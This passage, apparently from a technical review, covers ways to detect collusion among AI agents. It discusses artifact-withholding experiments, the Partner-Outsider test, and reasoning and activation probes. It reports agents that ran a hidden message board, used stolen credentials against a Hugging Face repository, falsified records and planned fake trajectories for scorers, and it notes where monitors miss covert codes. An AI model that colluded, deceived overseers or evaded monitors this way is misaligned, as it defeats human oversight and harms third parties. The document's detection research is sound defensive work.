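Putting many agents in one repository and hiding the notes from half of them would take fewer resources, but the agents without the notes would still see code and file names left by agents that had read them. Medical researchers call this contamination, and *Key considerations for designing, conducting and analysing a cluster randomized trial* (Hemming and Taljaard, 2023) explains that it makes an effect look smaller. If the notes indirectly had their full effect on a quarter of the 100 runs without them, the difference in the invented trial would fall to about 13 points and the interval would include zero.

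Agents in one environment also do not provide independent evidence. If agents follow one another's choice of directory name, most might settle on `out` in one repository and `results` in another. An experiment with a single shared repository would show only one of these outcomes, however many agents it included, and an overseer could mistake that outcome for a general effect of sharing.

The loss of information can be calculated. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, a guide to planning trials, gives the standard formula for how much larger a trial must be when it randomises groups:

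design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

Here m is the number of agents per environment, and the intracluster correlation coefficient (ICC) measures how alike agents in the same environment are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With 20 agents per environment and an ICC of 0.5, the design effect is 10.5, so 200 agents in ten environments provide about as much information as 19 independent agents. The guide gives typical ICCs of 0.01 to 0.10 for teaching programmes, but agents that copy one another could have much higher ICCs.

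Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026), in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, tested whether contact changes copies of a model. Groups of eight copies discussed a budget for 30 rounds, then answered an unrelated personality questionnaire. Their answers shifted about 0.18 points per trait more than those of copies that received the same background documents but did not talk. Zheng and colleagues conclude that each group should count as one observation. The conclusion is sound, but talking may not explain the whole shift. Copies that wrote alone for a similar number of steps also shifted, and the difference between their shift and that of the copies that talked could be due to chance.

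Hemming and Taljaard recommend adding environments rather than agents per environment when there is a choice. The smallest useful trial has eight environments, four with the notes and four without. There are 70 ways to split eight environments into two equal groups, so the most extreme result has a two-sided p-value of 2/70, or about 0.03. With six environments there are only 20 ways, and no result can have a p-value below 0.10.

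### When the notes were merely useful

Suppose the notes in the invented trial say that the test server cuts off any test longer than a minute. An agent that reads this has a good reason to choose a plan with short tests, and would have chosen the same plan if it had discovered the cutoff itself. The trial would still show a 17-point effect, even though no agent was trying to match another.

A third group of runs can check for this. The overseer keeps the notes private but adds the fact about the server to every agent's instructions. If agents then match in about 62% of runs, that fact is enough to explain the effect. If they match in about 45%, something else in the notes matters, such as seeing which plan another agent picked.

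Copying a plan can also be sensible, since an agent may reasonably assume that somebody has already tried it. Copying may still be collusion, depending on whether the company had required each agent to choose its own tests.

### Delaying an artifact

The overseer can also release the notes after a random delay instead of hiding them altogether. Suppose agents tend to switch to the short tests in the afternoon. If a slow server causes the switch, it should come at the same time regardless of when the notes appear. If the notes cause it, runs that get them at noon should switch earlier than runs that get them at three. A delay also lets the overseer study an artifact that agents eventually need for their work.

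Agents may ignore a late artifact because they have stopped looking. In one set of runs by Abrahamsson and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra agents all looked at the store at the start, when it was empty, and had no instruction to check the workspace again. For 29 agents, a partner later saved the half they needed, but 16 of them had already submitted an answer and the other 13 never listed the store again. An overseer who delayed artifacts in this setting would find almost no effect, even for data that the agents needed.

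### Rewording or replacing it

An overseer who suspects agents of using a private code can reword an artifact without changing its meaning. For example, "Long tests time out, so use these twelve" might become "These dozen finish, while the slow ones hit the limit". If an agent then behaves differently, it was responding to the wording. It could be reading a private code, or it could be searching for the phrase "time out". If its behaviour stays the same, the agent may still be following the note's meaning. Renaming files needs special care because it breaks any program that opens them by name.

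Replacing the notes with notes from an unrelated run tests whether their content matters. Lowe and colleagues point out that an agent accustomed to messages may fail when they disappear, even if they contained nothing useful. Replacement avoids this problem because the agents still have something to read. Each agent should get notes from a different run, because giving all four agents in a repository the same notes would introduce a new common cause of matching. Any matching above the 45% baseline then cannot come from the agents reading one another's notes.

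A substitute must also fit the situation in which it appears. In *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening*, Denamganaï (2026) rejected swapping in a seller's message from another round because it would refer to the wrong prices and events. It might also imply the same action as the original, in which case even an attentive reader would act the same way and seem to ignore the message. Denamganaï instead used several messages that the seller could have sent at that moment. The equivalent for coding agents is several sets of notes from the same stage of the same task.

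The apparent author should also stay the same. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment that presented the same wrong claims either as a model's own thoughts or as coming from a user, a tool or a memory. Models explicitly corrected the claims 23 to 93 percentage points more often when they were not presented as the model's own.

### Planting a marked artifact

Researchers can test whether agents use what they find by planting an artifact in the environment. Abrahamsson and colleagues put both halves of the calculation into the store before any agent started. Gemini 3.7 Flash agents had never saved a half in 100 earlier runs in the original laboratory, which made them seem uninterested in the store. With the halves already there, both agents reached the right answer in all 50 runs. The agents could therefore already use another agent's data in the earlier runs, but no agent had left any in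 the store.

To trace where a choice came from, the overseer can add a harmless mark that agents would not produce on their own. For example, it could add a dummy test with a random name to `quick_tests.txt` and record every agent that runs it. An isolated agent has practically no chance of inventing the same name, so an agent that runs the dummy test must have got the name from the file or from someone who had read it. Putting a different mark in each file would show which file was the source.

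An overseer might also use a mark as a tripwire, by leaving a fake password where no assigned task should take an agent and raising an alarm if anyone tries it. An alarm would show that an agent went somewhere unexpected, but not that it was working with another agent. An agent that leaves the password alone may have missed it or recognised it as a test.

Planting an artifact shows only how agents use something the overseer left, so the overseer still needs the log to establish that agents leave such artifacts for one another. A seemingly harmless file can also cause harm, as the empty contact list in the AI Village showed. The overseer should keep a list of planted artifacts and remove them after the test.

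### Putting a fresh copy in the suspect's place

If a suspect agent behaves oddly because of the task or its model, a fresh copy in the same position should behave the same way. The copy should behave differently if the cause is something private to the original, such as an arrangement with another agent.

*Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) made this replacement in pairs of agents that checked each other's work. The rules allowed an agent to accept its partner's work only after reading the complete log, which was always too long for the short messages they could exchange. The rules therefore required agents to reject the work every time, but the scoring usually rewarded accepting it. Cahyono waited until both agents had accepted unverified work twice, saved the history, and restarted from it many times with one thing changed. The experiment used 15 histories from each of three models.

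In one version, the rewards stopped and a fresh copy of the same model replaced one agent. The agents that stayed kept accepting in 73%, 99% and 56% of their decisions, depending on the model, while the new agents never accepted. Each new agent had the same model, task and partner as the one it replaced, so the difference had to come from the original agents' memories.

The contrast fades if the overseer waits too long. When the rewards continued, newcomers also rejected at first, but many soon learned to accept. Within five rounds, the habit had returned in 15 of 30 GPT-6 Luna pairs with one experienced member, compared with 2 of 15 pairs in which both members were new.

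The replacement agent must also start without any of its predecessor's private memory. Cahyono deleted one part of this memory at a time (the past chat, the private reflections or the reasons given with each verdict), and the behaviour continued in eight of nine combinations of model and deleted part. When agents share files, some of the memory may be in those files, where the replacement can read it.

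### Restarting from a saved point

Several of these designs continue a run from the middle, which saves time but can introduce errors. Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored saved environments in which tools sometimes failed at random. The five restored copies of each environment always matched one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 of 24 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved files did not include the position of the random-number generator, and restoring that position removed the differences. An overseer should therefore compare restored runs with the original before making any change.

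Language models also vary their answers, so a restarted agent may act differently even if nobody has edited anything. To account for this, *ReplayRCA* (2026) restarts a run five times with one action changed and five times with the original action as a placebo, then subtracts one result from the other.

### The Partner-Outsider test

Denamganaï combines rewording with a fresh copy. If a message contains a private code, the partner who knows the code should react to the exact wording, while an outsider in the partner's position should not. The difference between their reactions is called Partner-Outsider Positive Listening (PoPLi).

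For each decision chosen from the logged runs, Denamganaï resent the partner's original prompt to the model, with the speaker's message either unchanged or reworded by another model. The outsider was a fresh copy of the same model that saw the same public history, but not the partner's private instructions, memory or notes. Because each replay covers only one decision, there is no need to restore the rest of the market.

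Each version of the message got five replies, and the original got five more to show how much replies vary anyway. The distance between two sets of replies is half the sum of the differences in how often each action occurs. It is 0 if the sets have the same mix of actions and 1 if they have no action in common. Then

listening to wording = distance(original, reworded) − distance(original, original again)

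PoPLi = partner's listening − outsider's listening

For example, suppose the partner keeps its price in all five replies to the original message, four of the five repeats, and one of the five replies to the reworded message, and cuts it in the others. The distance from the original replies is 0.8 for the reworded message and 0.2 for the repeats, so the partner's listening score is 0.6. If both distances are 0.2 for the outsider, its score is 0 and PoPLi is 0.6.

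Denamganaï ran the test in the double auction used by Agrawal and colleagues, with three sellers, three buyers and ten trading hours. Two of the sellers were the suspected speaker and partner. In the conditions with a code, the partner's instructions defined a message beginning with S as "hold your price" and one beginning with L as "lower it". A script generated the speaker's messages and set the first letter at random without changing the meaning.

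The test covered five conditions with ten markets each and replayed 40 decisions per condition. For comparison, a language model judged from the messages whether each market contained collusion. One version read only the speaker's messages, and another read all the sellers' messages.

| Condition | PoPLi (95% interval) | Flagged from speaker's messages | Flagged from all sellers' messages |
|---|---|---|---|
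| No collusion | −0.02 (−0.09 to 0.04) | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Joint reward, neutral messages | −0.01 (−0.13 to 0.10) | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Joint reward, openly stated intention | −0.10 (−0.22 to 0.00) | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Joint reward and code | 0.59 (0.41 to 0.75) | 0 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Code and stated intention that agree | 0.48 (0.32 to 0.64) | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Code and stated intention that conflict | 0.53 (0.30 to 0.74) | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

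The last two rows cover different hours of the same ten markets. PoPLi clearly separated the conditions with a code from those without one, but neither monitor did. The monitor that read everything flagged fewer markets with the basic code than markets with no collusion, and it never identified the two colluding sellers.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the monitors. The script gave the speaker the same kinds of messages with the basic code as with a joint reward alone, so nobody could have told those two conditions apart by reading the messages. In the markets labelled "no collusion", other sellers also talked openly about price floors, so the monitor may have been detecting real attempts to fix prices that the experimenter had not arranged.

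The controls mostly support the result. When unedited prompts were replayed, the most common reply matched the logged action in 84% of cases from the earlier markets and 92% from the later ones. A model judged that the rewordings kept the original meaning in all 80 earlier cases and 151 of the 160 later ones, although the same model had written them.

It is less certain that the outsider was paying attention. It raised its price in 89% of its replies to unedited messages, so any reaction would have been hard to detect. Denamganaï therefore rescored the replies relative to each agent's own usual price, and the gap between conditions remained. To check whether the outsider responded to meaning, Denamganaï used a method from Jaques and colleagues, comparing the outsider's replies with its average reply to other messages the speaker might have sent. When the speaker stated an intention openly,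 the outsider's score was 0.05, with an interval that barely excluded zero.

### What the Partner-Outsider test misses

A code can depend on the choice of subject rather than the wording. If the speaker mentions the weather to mean "hold" and transport costs to mean "lower", a good rewording keeps the subject, so the partner still understands. PoPLi would then be zero even if the partner always followed the code.

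The test also cannot detect collusion that arises from shared incentives alone. In the second condition, the two sellers earned a bonus on their combined profit, and the messages contained nothing to act on. PoPLi was correctly near zero because there was no private channel. An overseer would be wrong to conclude from this that the sellers were not colluding.

If the agents and the outsider are all copies of one model that learned a convention in training, the outsider will react to it too, and the difference will shrink. Denamganaï suggests adding an outsider based on a different company's model. The test also edits only the latest message, so it can miss a convention set up in earlier ones. The experimenter gave the agents this code and a script sent it, so the results do not show whether the test would catch a code that agents had invented, or agents that expected the test and had agreed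 on a way to verify their messages.

### From messages to artifacts

The overseer could apply the same comparison to files. It would use the log to find decisions that agent B made after reading an artifact from agent A, then replay B's prompt with the artifact reworded. An outsider would get B's task and the public contents of the repository, but not B's private instructions or memory. For example, the overseer could shuffle the twelve tests in `quick_tests.txt`. If B skipped its security scan only when a certain test came first, and the outsider's behaviour didn't depend on the order, B would probably be following a private convention.

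No known study has yet tested this extension. Denamganaï edited only messages. Abrahamsson and colleagues withheld and planted stored values but did not reword them or compare a partner with an outsider.

This kind of test would be harder to run with artifacts. An agent may read a file long before it acts and quote it repeatedly in between, so the overseer would have to edit every copy in the prompt consistently. A file may also have dozens of readers and no obvious partner, and testing each reader against an outsider would require the same kind of correction for multiple comparisons as testing 190 pairs of agents. Some traces, such as a posted price of 1.81, cannot be reworded at all.

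More fundamentally, PoPLi depends on a secret that the outsider does not share, and tacit coordination often involves no secret. Any copy of the model that found the list of twelve tests might use it, and any seller can follow a rival's price. The partner and the outsider would then react alike, and PoPLi would be near zero even if the artifact had changed everyone's behaviour. To detect this influence, the overseer still has to withhold the artifact and see what changes.

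## Reading artifacts, reasoning and internal activations

Suppose the overseer withholds `quick_tests.txt` and agent B goes back to running all 300 tests. The file must have changed B's behaviour. But B may have assumed it was part of the company's setup, or may have known that another agent wrote it and that the rules forbade copying. To find out which, the overseer can examine what agents wrote in shared places, the reasoning they produced before acting, and the numbers inside the model while it ran.

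| Evidence | Who can usually get it | Where it has helped | Where it has fallen short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artifacts | Whoever runs the shared environment | The message boards used by OpenAI's agents | Plans that nobody wrote down in a shared place |
| Reasoning | Whoever runs the agents, if the model's developer releases it | Agents that wrote that they were going out of bounds | Sellers that gave accurate reasons for high prices |
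| Activations | Whoever hosts the model itself | Agents that researchers had told to collude | Agents that colluded without being told to |

### How METR read the message board

METR's investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. This was far more than they could read themselves, so during six days at OpenAI they had AI agents do most of the reading, using roughly $400,000 in API credits that OpenAI provided free. That is about $300 per transcript. At the same rate, reading the transcripts of 30,000 agents (the invented figure used earlier) would cost about $9 million, so this kind of reading makes sense only after something else has raised a suspicion.

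The investigators first had to find the messages among about 20 million entries in the part of the package store that held the main board. Agents put "zz" in front of their messages, and 1.2 million entries began with it. The investigators analysed those entries and worked with an OpenAI researcher to check that the rest did not look like deliberate communication. Without this prefix, the messages would have been much harder to separate from the other entries.

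Language-model classifiers then sorted the messages by topic and searched the transcripts for specific kinds of behaviour. Other agents, running on GPT-5.6 Sol, traced messages to the agents that wrote and read them. The investigators checked selected passages by hand, but these agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and METR says it had to rely on them substantially.

The readers made mistakes. The classifier that looked for falsified command results missed several cases, including that of PHASEONE10841, the agent that had started the board. METR thinks this was mostly because the falsification was complex and happened in background processes. Another classifier found that at least 20% of agents were clearly interested in tampering with their transcripts, whereas looser criteria had given about 50%. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a figure, and another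 invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

The analysis agents also tended to side with the agents they were reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository and gave it a harmless-sounding description. The analysis agent's summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analysis agent to review the case, it suggested that the first may have overstated the problem, because other agents on the board had approved the change. GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that it deliberately misled the investigators, although they noticed no instance of this.

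OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. An agent that read the board but stayed out of the attack would have been less likely to appear in that sample, so the sample was a poor basis for estimating how many readers joined the attack. OpenAI later supplied 1,196 transcripts, selected because they mentioned the board's location, and METR revised its report substantially after seeing more data.

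### Reading many agents' artifacts together

One agent received a message on the board that read, "you are firstflagPOISONED so NO scoring value loss". This is nearly meaningless on its own. Other messages show that agents called themselves "poisoned" once they had seen their task's answer by a forbidden route, because they expected the scorer to disqualify them. The sender was arguing that the recipient had no score left to lose, so it should run a risky experiment for the group.

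Comparing transcripts from different agents also revealed who was directing the work. METR sampled 30 transcripts at random and found that in nine, the agent had received assignments that came from a single coordinator, sometimes through other agents. Someone reading only one of those nine would have seen a request from another agent, but not where it had started.

With so much material, a suspicious reader can usually find what looks like coordination, as Denamganaï's text monitor did in most of the markets without arranged collusion. An overseer can measure how often this happens by mixing in artifacts from isolated runs without telling the reader which they are. If the reader finds coordination in 20% of the isolated groups, where there can be none, a similar finding about a real group deserves little weight.

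Even a perfect monitor of agents' messages can find only what the agents have written. In *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, Mohsin and Rahman (2026) simulated committees of three to eight agents that discussed a choice in public and then voted. In 1,000 of the runs, some members were secretly told to push the worse option. In 57% of these runs, none of those members argued for it in public before the vote. Mohsin and Rahman labelled which option each message supported and trained a program to detect collusion from the labels. With false alarms limited to 1%, the program caught only 5% of the attempts. Most of the silent attempts failed, so the public discussion was more informative about the attempts that did harm.

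### Reasoning that admits to breaking rules

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. OpenAI claimed that monitoring this reasoning would have given more than a day's warning of the Hugging Face breach, but it made this claim in hindsight, after it had studied the agents' behaviour. A test on one known incident cannot show how many harmless runs the monitor would also flag. An earlier alert might not have stopped the attack either, since staff did not stop the run after the alarm in June.

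The claim is plausible, though, because the agents' reasoning was frank. According to METR, agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was unethical and outside their tasks, but joined in because they thought it would help the others. They also discussed in detail how to falsify the record of their actions, and one considered writing a "sanitized fake trajectory" for the scorer to find. They showed no interest in disguising their reasoning, even though anyone with the full transcript could read it.

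METR is not sure why, but suggests that the agents may have learned that their chains of thought are not scored, because OpenAI tries to avoid training its models on them. If so, the usefulness of this evidence depends on how a developer trains its models. Penalising suspicious reasoning, for example, might only make the reasoning look better.

Outsiders, like the researchers who found the agents' wiki, often can't see the reasoning at all. METR had the raw text for its transcripts, but OpenAI let it publish only thirty raw excerpts.

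### Accurate reasoning and high prices

In *Faithful yet Collusive*, Lee and Park (2026) asked whether reading the reasoning of pricing agents would reveal collusion. They tested nine language models in a market based on the one Fish and colleagues used, with two sellers running on the same model for 300 rounds. They then repeated the experiment with three sellers and eight of the models.

Lee and Park measured two ways reasoning can be inaccurate. The first is naming the wrong influences. An agent might say it was reacting to its rival's price when that price had no effect on the agent. To check this, Lee and Park had another language model list the causes and effects each agent mentioned, and they used statistical tests to look for the same links in the data. For example, they tested whether a rival's past prices helped to predict the agent's next price. A score of 1 means the two sets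 of links were identical.

The second is misstating intentions. Lee and Park used keywords to label the reasoning in each round as cooperative, competitive or neutral. They gave the agent's price the same labels, depending on whether it was above, below or close to its rival's previous price. The price rule counts a seller that matches its rival as neutral even if both charge the monopoly price, so it measures an agent's stance towards its rival rather than harm to customers.

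With two sellers, four of the nine models earned more than the competitive profit:

| Model | Profit-gain index, two sellers | Profit-gain index, three sellers | Match between stated and actual influences, two sellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 0.36 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.94 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.86 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.89 |

GPT-5 described the influences on its prices more accurately than any other model, yet it earned more than half of the extra profit available to a cartel. An overseer who treated accurate reasoning as a sign of good behaviour would have cleared it. Mistral's profits were only slightly above the competitive level, but its reasoning contained no cooperative language, so a search for such language would not have flagged the model.

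The claim in the paper's subtitle that monitoring reasoning "cannot" detect collusion is too strong. Claude Sonnet 4.5 colluded the most and openly stated its cooperative intentions in its reasoning, and Lee and Park accept that a regulator could have identified the coordination from that reasoning. The model's low score for influences may not mean that its account was false. If sellers settle on a steady price, the data contain little variation from which a statistical test could recover what influenced them. The experiment is also too small to establish a general relationship between accuracy and collusion, since it tested only nine models, with six runs of each in the three-seller version.

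OpenAI's claim and these results are compatible because they concern different kinds of evidence. An agent that uses stolen credentials breaks a rule by itself, so one sentence in its reasoning can be enough to raise an alarm. A seller that writes "my rival has kept its price up, so I will too" has described an ordinary business decision. The harm comes from two sellers deciding the same way, and neither has to intend it. Similarly, if each of the four coding agents writes that it found a list of quick tests and used it, each has described an ordinary decision. To recognise the problem, the monitor would need to know that none of them ran the other 288 tests.

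### Plans that agents don't carry out

Agents sometimes do less than their messages suggest. Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *COLOSSEUM*, compared what agents said with what they did in cooperative tasks such as sharing out software jobs or transferring hospital patients. The agents first discussed a plan over several rounds, and then each made its own choices. A formula scored the combined result, so the researchers could calculate the harm that a colluding group caused:

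regret = score of the best joint result − score of the actual result

This is the whole group's loss, whereas the regret in the audit by Hartline and colleagues is a single seller's. Because agents rarely find the best result even when they all cooperate, Nakamura and colleagues recommend using the result of a normal run as the reference. If the best possible score is 100, a normal run scores 90, and a run with a suspected group scores 70, the loss to attribute to the group is 20 points, not 30.

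They describe a colluding agent as if it were maximising a mixture of two goals:

(1 − λ) × the shared goal + λ × the colluding group's goal

An agent with λ = 0 works only for everyone's benefit, and one with λ = 1 works only for its group's. The value implied by an agent's instructions can differ from the one that fits its behaviour. Nakamura and colleagues call it unprompted collusion when the instructions imply zero but the value that fits the behaviour is not zero. To look for this, they gave two agents a private channel without telling them to collude. They report that most of the nineteen models tested showed some tendency to collude.

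The private messages are not always clear evidence of collusion. In a classroom task, one agent with no instruction to collude told its partner which job it was taking and suggested that they avoid duplicating work, which could be ordinary teamwork. Another agent, which had been instructed to collude, proposed steering the others towards the heavy work while the pair did something lighter. The researchers supplied the private channel, so the results show how agents use one but not whether they would create one.

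Nakamura and colleagues also found what they call "collusion on paper", in which agents planned in their messages to collude but often chose actions that were not collusive. The group may have coordinated badly, or its goal may have been out of reach. A monitor that checked only the messages would count these cases as collusion, while one that checked only the outcome would miss the attempt. Some groups also caused harm that their messages had not revealed.

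An overseer who finds a note proposing that everyone skip the slow tests should check the log to see whether anyone did. A poor result doesn't prove collusion either, because confused agents also produce poor results. The calculation also requires a formula for the value of the group's work, which most software projects don't have.

### What a linear probe measures

As a language model processes text, it computes lists of numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the results to get a score. For example, with activations of 2, −1 and 0.5 and weights of 0.6, −0.8 and 0, the score is 1.2 + 0.8 + 0 = 2. Real probes use thousands of numbers. Researchers collect activations from agents known to be colluding and agents known to be honest, then use a standard statistical procedure to find the weights that best separate the two groups.

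Researchers usually report a probe's accuracy as an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen guilty case scores higher than a randomly chosen innocent one. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

A high AUROC does not guarantee a useful detector. Suppose a detector scores five of 100 innocent groups above all ten colluding groups, and the other 95 below them. Its AUROC is 0.95, but an overseer who can tolerate only one false alarm will catch none of the colluding groups.

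*Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) tests probes on groups of agents with a benchmark called NARCBench. The benchmark's main part has 50 scenarios in which a committee of four votes on two options. In half the runs, two members have instructions to steer the vote and a private channel for planning. The probe scores each member, and a rule then combines the four scores into one for the group.

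One rule takes the highest score. Another takes the average of the top two scores and subtracts the average of the bottom two. If the scores are 2.1, 1.7, 0.2 and −0.4, the first rule gives 2.1 and the second gives 2.0. If they are 2.1, 0.1, 0 and −0.2, the first rule still gives 2.1 but the second gives only 1.2, because only one member has a high score.

Probes on all four models that Rose and colleagues tested reached an AUROC of 1.00 on the committees. The probes also worked on a card game with two secret partners, where the best rule for each model reached 0.99 or more. Claude Sonnet, given examples from the committees and transcripts of the same card game, caught only 11 of the 20 colluding runs. The probes did worse on six unfamiliar kinds of task, including code review and news writing. With false alarms limited to 1% on those tasks, the best rule caught 38% of colluding runs.

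### Detecting the instruction instead of the decision

In the NARCBench committees, every colluder had instructions to collude and no honest member did. A probe could therefore get a perfect score by detecting the instructions, whatever the agent decided. Mohsin and Rahman tested this by adding agents that received the same instructions and refused. A probe built like NARCBench's gave colluders and refusers similar scores, with an AUROC of 0.46.

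They then trained a better probe, using refusers and other innocent agents as examples of honesty. It caught 86% of collusion attempts at a false-alarm rate of 1% and separated colluders from refusers perfectly. But when they removed the instructions from the text and rescored the same replies, the AUROC for colluders against refusers fell to 0.61. Most of the probe's apparent performance had come from the instructions, including a note that told the refusers they had declined.

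Mohsin and Rahman isolated the decision by giving agents identical instructions and letting each choose whether to join. A probe trained on those choices still had an AUROC of 0.73 after they removed the instructions, so activations seem to carry some information about what an agent has decided. The probe is not yet accurate enough for a practical alarm, since the best version caught 45% of attempts at a false-alarm rate of 1%, and more training examples did not help.

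Agents can also acquire a goal in training. Mohsin and Rahman trained some agents on replies from colluders, and these agents pushed the worse option without being told to. Their stronger probe distinguished these agents from agents trained on honest replies, with an AUROC of 0.995. That is encouraging because OpenAI believes its agents learned to improvise message boards in training. But at its original alarm threshold, the probe also flagged 21% of the runs with honestly trained agents, and it may have been responding to the style of the colluders' replies.

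Tacit coordination is even harder to detect, because the agents may have neither an instruction nor a goal to collude. Rose and colleagues ran the closest test, using a task like Cahyono's in which two agents accept or reject each other's work without being able to check it properly. They counted a round as collusive if at least one agent colluded with its partner, which happened in 229 of 480 rounds. Three of their five detection methods did no better than chance, and the best had an AUROC of 0.73. They do not know whether the agents colluded deliberately or just used poor judgement.

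Two studies of the same kind of task disagree about whether the agents' text reveals collusion. Rose and colleagues had a language model search the agents' explanations and reflections, and it found reasoning about collusion in only two of the 229 rounds. Mohsin and Rahman's probe performed at chance, but a simple classifier that counted words reached 0.89 because the agents had openly discussed colluding in their channel. Rose and colleagues had generated their own episodes and searched different parts of the text, and either difference might explain the disagreement. An overseer should try the word count, which takes little compute, before seeking access to activations.

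Agents that deliberately conceal their coordination are harder to detect. Mohsin and Rahman's monitor caught 87% of attempts when colluders had no instructions to evade it, and 55% when they did.

### Agents that exchange activations

Some systems let agents pass activations to one another directly, which is faster than writing messages but leaves nothing in the transcript. Kaur, Chari and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Transcript*, built a monitor for this channel with three layers:

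1. The first measures how far the transmitted numbers are from their usual range in innocent exchanges.
2. The second compares the receiver's likely actions with its likely actions when the transmission is blocked or replaced by an innocent one.
3. The third breaks the numbers down into a small set of recurring features and looks for features that are rare or absent in innocent exchanges.

A layer's result counts only if the case exceeded the threshold at every earlier layer. Kaur and colleagues set the thresholds using only innocent exchanges, so the monitor does not need examples of past attacks.

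In simulated auctions where some bidders secretly tried to keep bids low, the average AUROC was 0.993 when both agents ran on the same model and 0.854 when they ran on different ones. Different models represent information differently, so the mixed pairs needed a translation step between one model's activations and the other's.

These figures come from favourable conditions. The four models were small, the researchers had planted the code, and they told the receiver to look for strategic intent in the transmission. The second layer also needs a matching run without the suspect transmission, which somebody would have to create. In auctions with 25 to 100 bidders, that layer alone had an AUROC of 1 at every size, while the full monitor ranged from 0.917 to 1. The strongest part of the monitor was therefore an intervention test like those in the previous section, not the inspection of activations.

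The monitor would also not apply to the repository or the package store, because agents there influence one another through text they read from files and never exchange activations.

### When the agents belong to different firms

An overseer can read a model's activations only with access to the machines that run it. A company that rents a closed model over the internet receives only text. Mohsin and Rahman note that their probes can't be used on such systems, because the probes need the internal state of every agent in the group. Kaur and colleagues likewise expect that a platform might be able to inspect the agents it hosts but only give instructions to agents that belong to others.

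Detecting coordination from activations is especially difficult when the agents belong to two rival sellers. Each firm could examine its own agent if it hosted the model, but neither would give its competitor access, and the marketplace's operator would see only prices and sales. The firms could send a regulator their probe scores instead of the activations, but scores from different models are not on a common scale. Mohsin and Rahman found that even with the same model, a threshold set for 1% false alarms on one task produced 2.5% or 4% on another. The regulator would need runs without coordination from each firm to set a separate threshold for each agent, and would have to trust the firms to supply them.

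## From a flag to a decision

A false-positive rate measures how often a test flags innocent runs. Someone deciding what to do about a flag needs to know what share of flags are correct, which depends heavily on how rare coordination is.

### Why most flags are wrong

Suppose a company runs 10,000 groups of agents a week, and ten of the groups coordinate against its rules. A screen catches 90% of the coordinated runs and wrongly flags 1% of the others, even after correcting for the many pairs it compares. It therefore flags 9 coordinated runs and about 100 innocent ones, and only 8% of its flags are right. (These numbers are invented, as are the costs below.)

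The overseer then applies a second test to the flagged runs. It catches 80% of coordinated runs and wrongly flags 2% of innocent ones, which leaves about 7 coordinated runs and 2 innocent ones. Now 78% of the flags are right, although the two tests together miss about three of the ten coordinated runs. The same result in odds is

(10 / 9,990) × (90% / 1%) × (80% / 2%) = 3.6

or 3.6 to 1 that a run flagged twice is coordinated.

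Multiplying the ratios like this assumes that the tests' errors are independent. Suppose the screen's 100 false flags all came from agents with impossible tasks, which tend to take the same shortcuts. If the second test also flags 80% of those runs, about 80 uncoordinated runs remain beside the 7 coordinated ones. The share of correct flags is then 8%, the same as before the second test. Even if only ten of the 100 false flags had this cause, the share would be 42% instead of 78%.

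An overseer can check for this by trying the second test on isolated runs that the screen has flagged. The test's false-positive rate might be 2% across all isolated runs but 80% among the flagged ones. The best second test is one in which the suspected common cause cannot produce a false positive, such as withholding an artifact from a random half of the runs.

### What each kind of evidence justifies

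Stronger evidence can justify actions that cost more or are harder to undo.

| Evidence | What it suggests | What it can justify |
|---|---|---|
| A screen flags the run | The run is unusual | Closer logging and saved copies of the artifacts |
| Agents match more often than isolated agents with the same task | Sharing a model and a task probably does not explain the match | Pausing the run |
| Behaviour changes when the overseer withholds an artifact | The artifact influences the agents | Closing or restricting the channel |
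| Artifacts and reasoning reveal what the agents were trying to do | The agents knowingly broke a rule, or did not | Retraining the model and reporting to outsiders |

For the four coding agents, a flag from the screen would justify saving every version of `quick_tests.txt`. If isolated agents rarely chose the same twelve tests, the overseer could hold back the agents' finished work. If hiding the file changed what B, C and D ran, the overseer could give each agent a private folder for its notes. Retraining would make sense only if new agents kept sharing such lists after the company told them not to.

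The evidence does not always arrive in this order. The alert of 27 June led OpenAI's staff straight to a message board, and anyone who can read such a board can tell without a baseline that agents are communicating. A warning to outsiders should not wait for the last row. If a company's passwords appear on a board, the company needs to know at once, whatever the agents meant to do with them.

Evidence about a group may also not hold for every member. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents that found the board and refused to join in. One called the activity "clearly unethical" and added, "We won't." Others took destructive steps to stop the transfer of private data. Classifying agents by who read the board would group all of these agents with the attackers, and training a model against everything that board readers did would also discourage the refusals.

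Closing a channel does little if the model has learned to look for one, as OpenAI found when a new board appeared within days of the wipe. The company is now building training tasks that teach models to distrust unauthorised instructions. It is also expanding its use of graders that reward an agent for reporting a broken task or stopping safely. These graders address impossible tasks, a common cause of the behaviour.

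The number of flags would have been a poor guide to when retraining was needed. In one training run that contributed to the model behind the attack, OpenAI found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed fairly constant, while serious cases, such as agents sharing data they should not have, rose sharply. OpenAI now plans to use severity thresholds to decide whether to contain a problem immediately, correct it during training or leave it until the next run.

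### The cost of a pause and the cost of waiting

Let C be the cost of pausing an innocent run, D the harm avoided by pausing a coordinated one, and p the probability that the flag is right. Pausing is worthwhile when pD is greater than (1 − p)C, which means when

p > C / (C + D)

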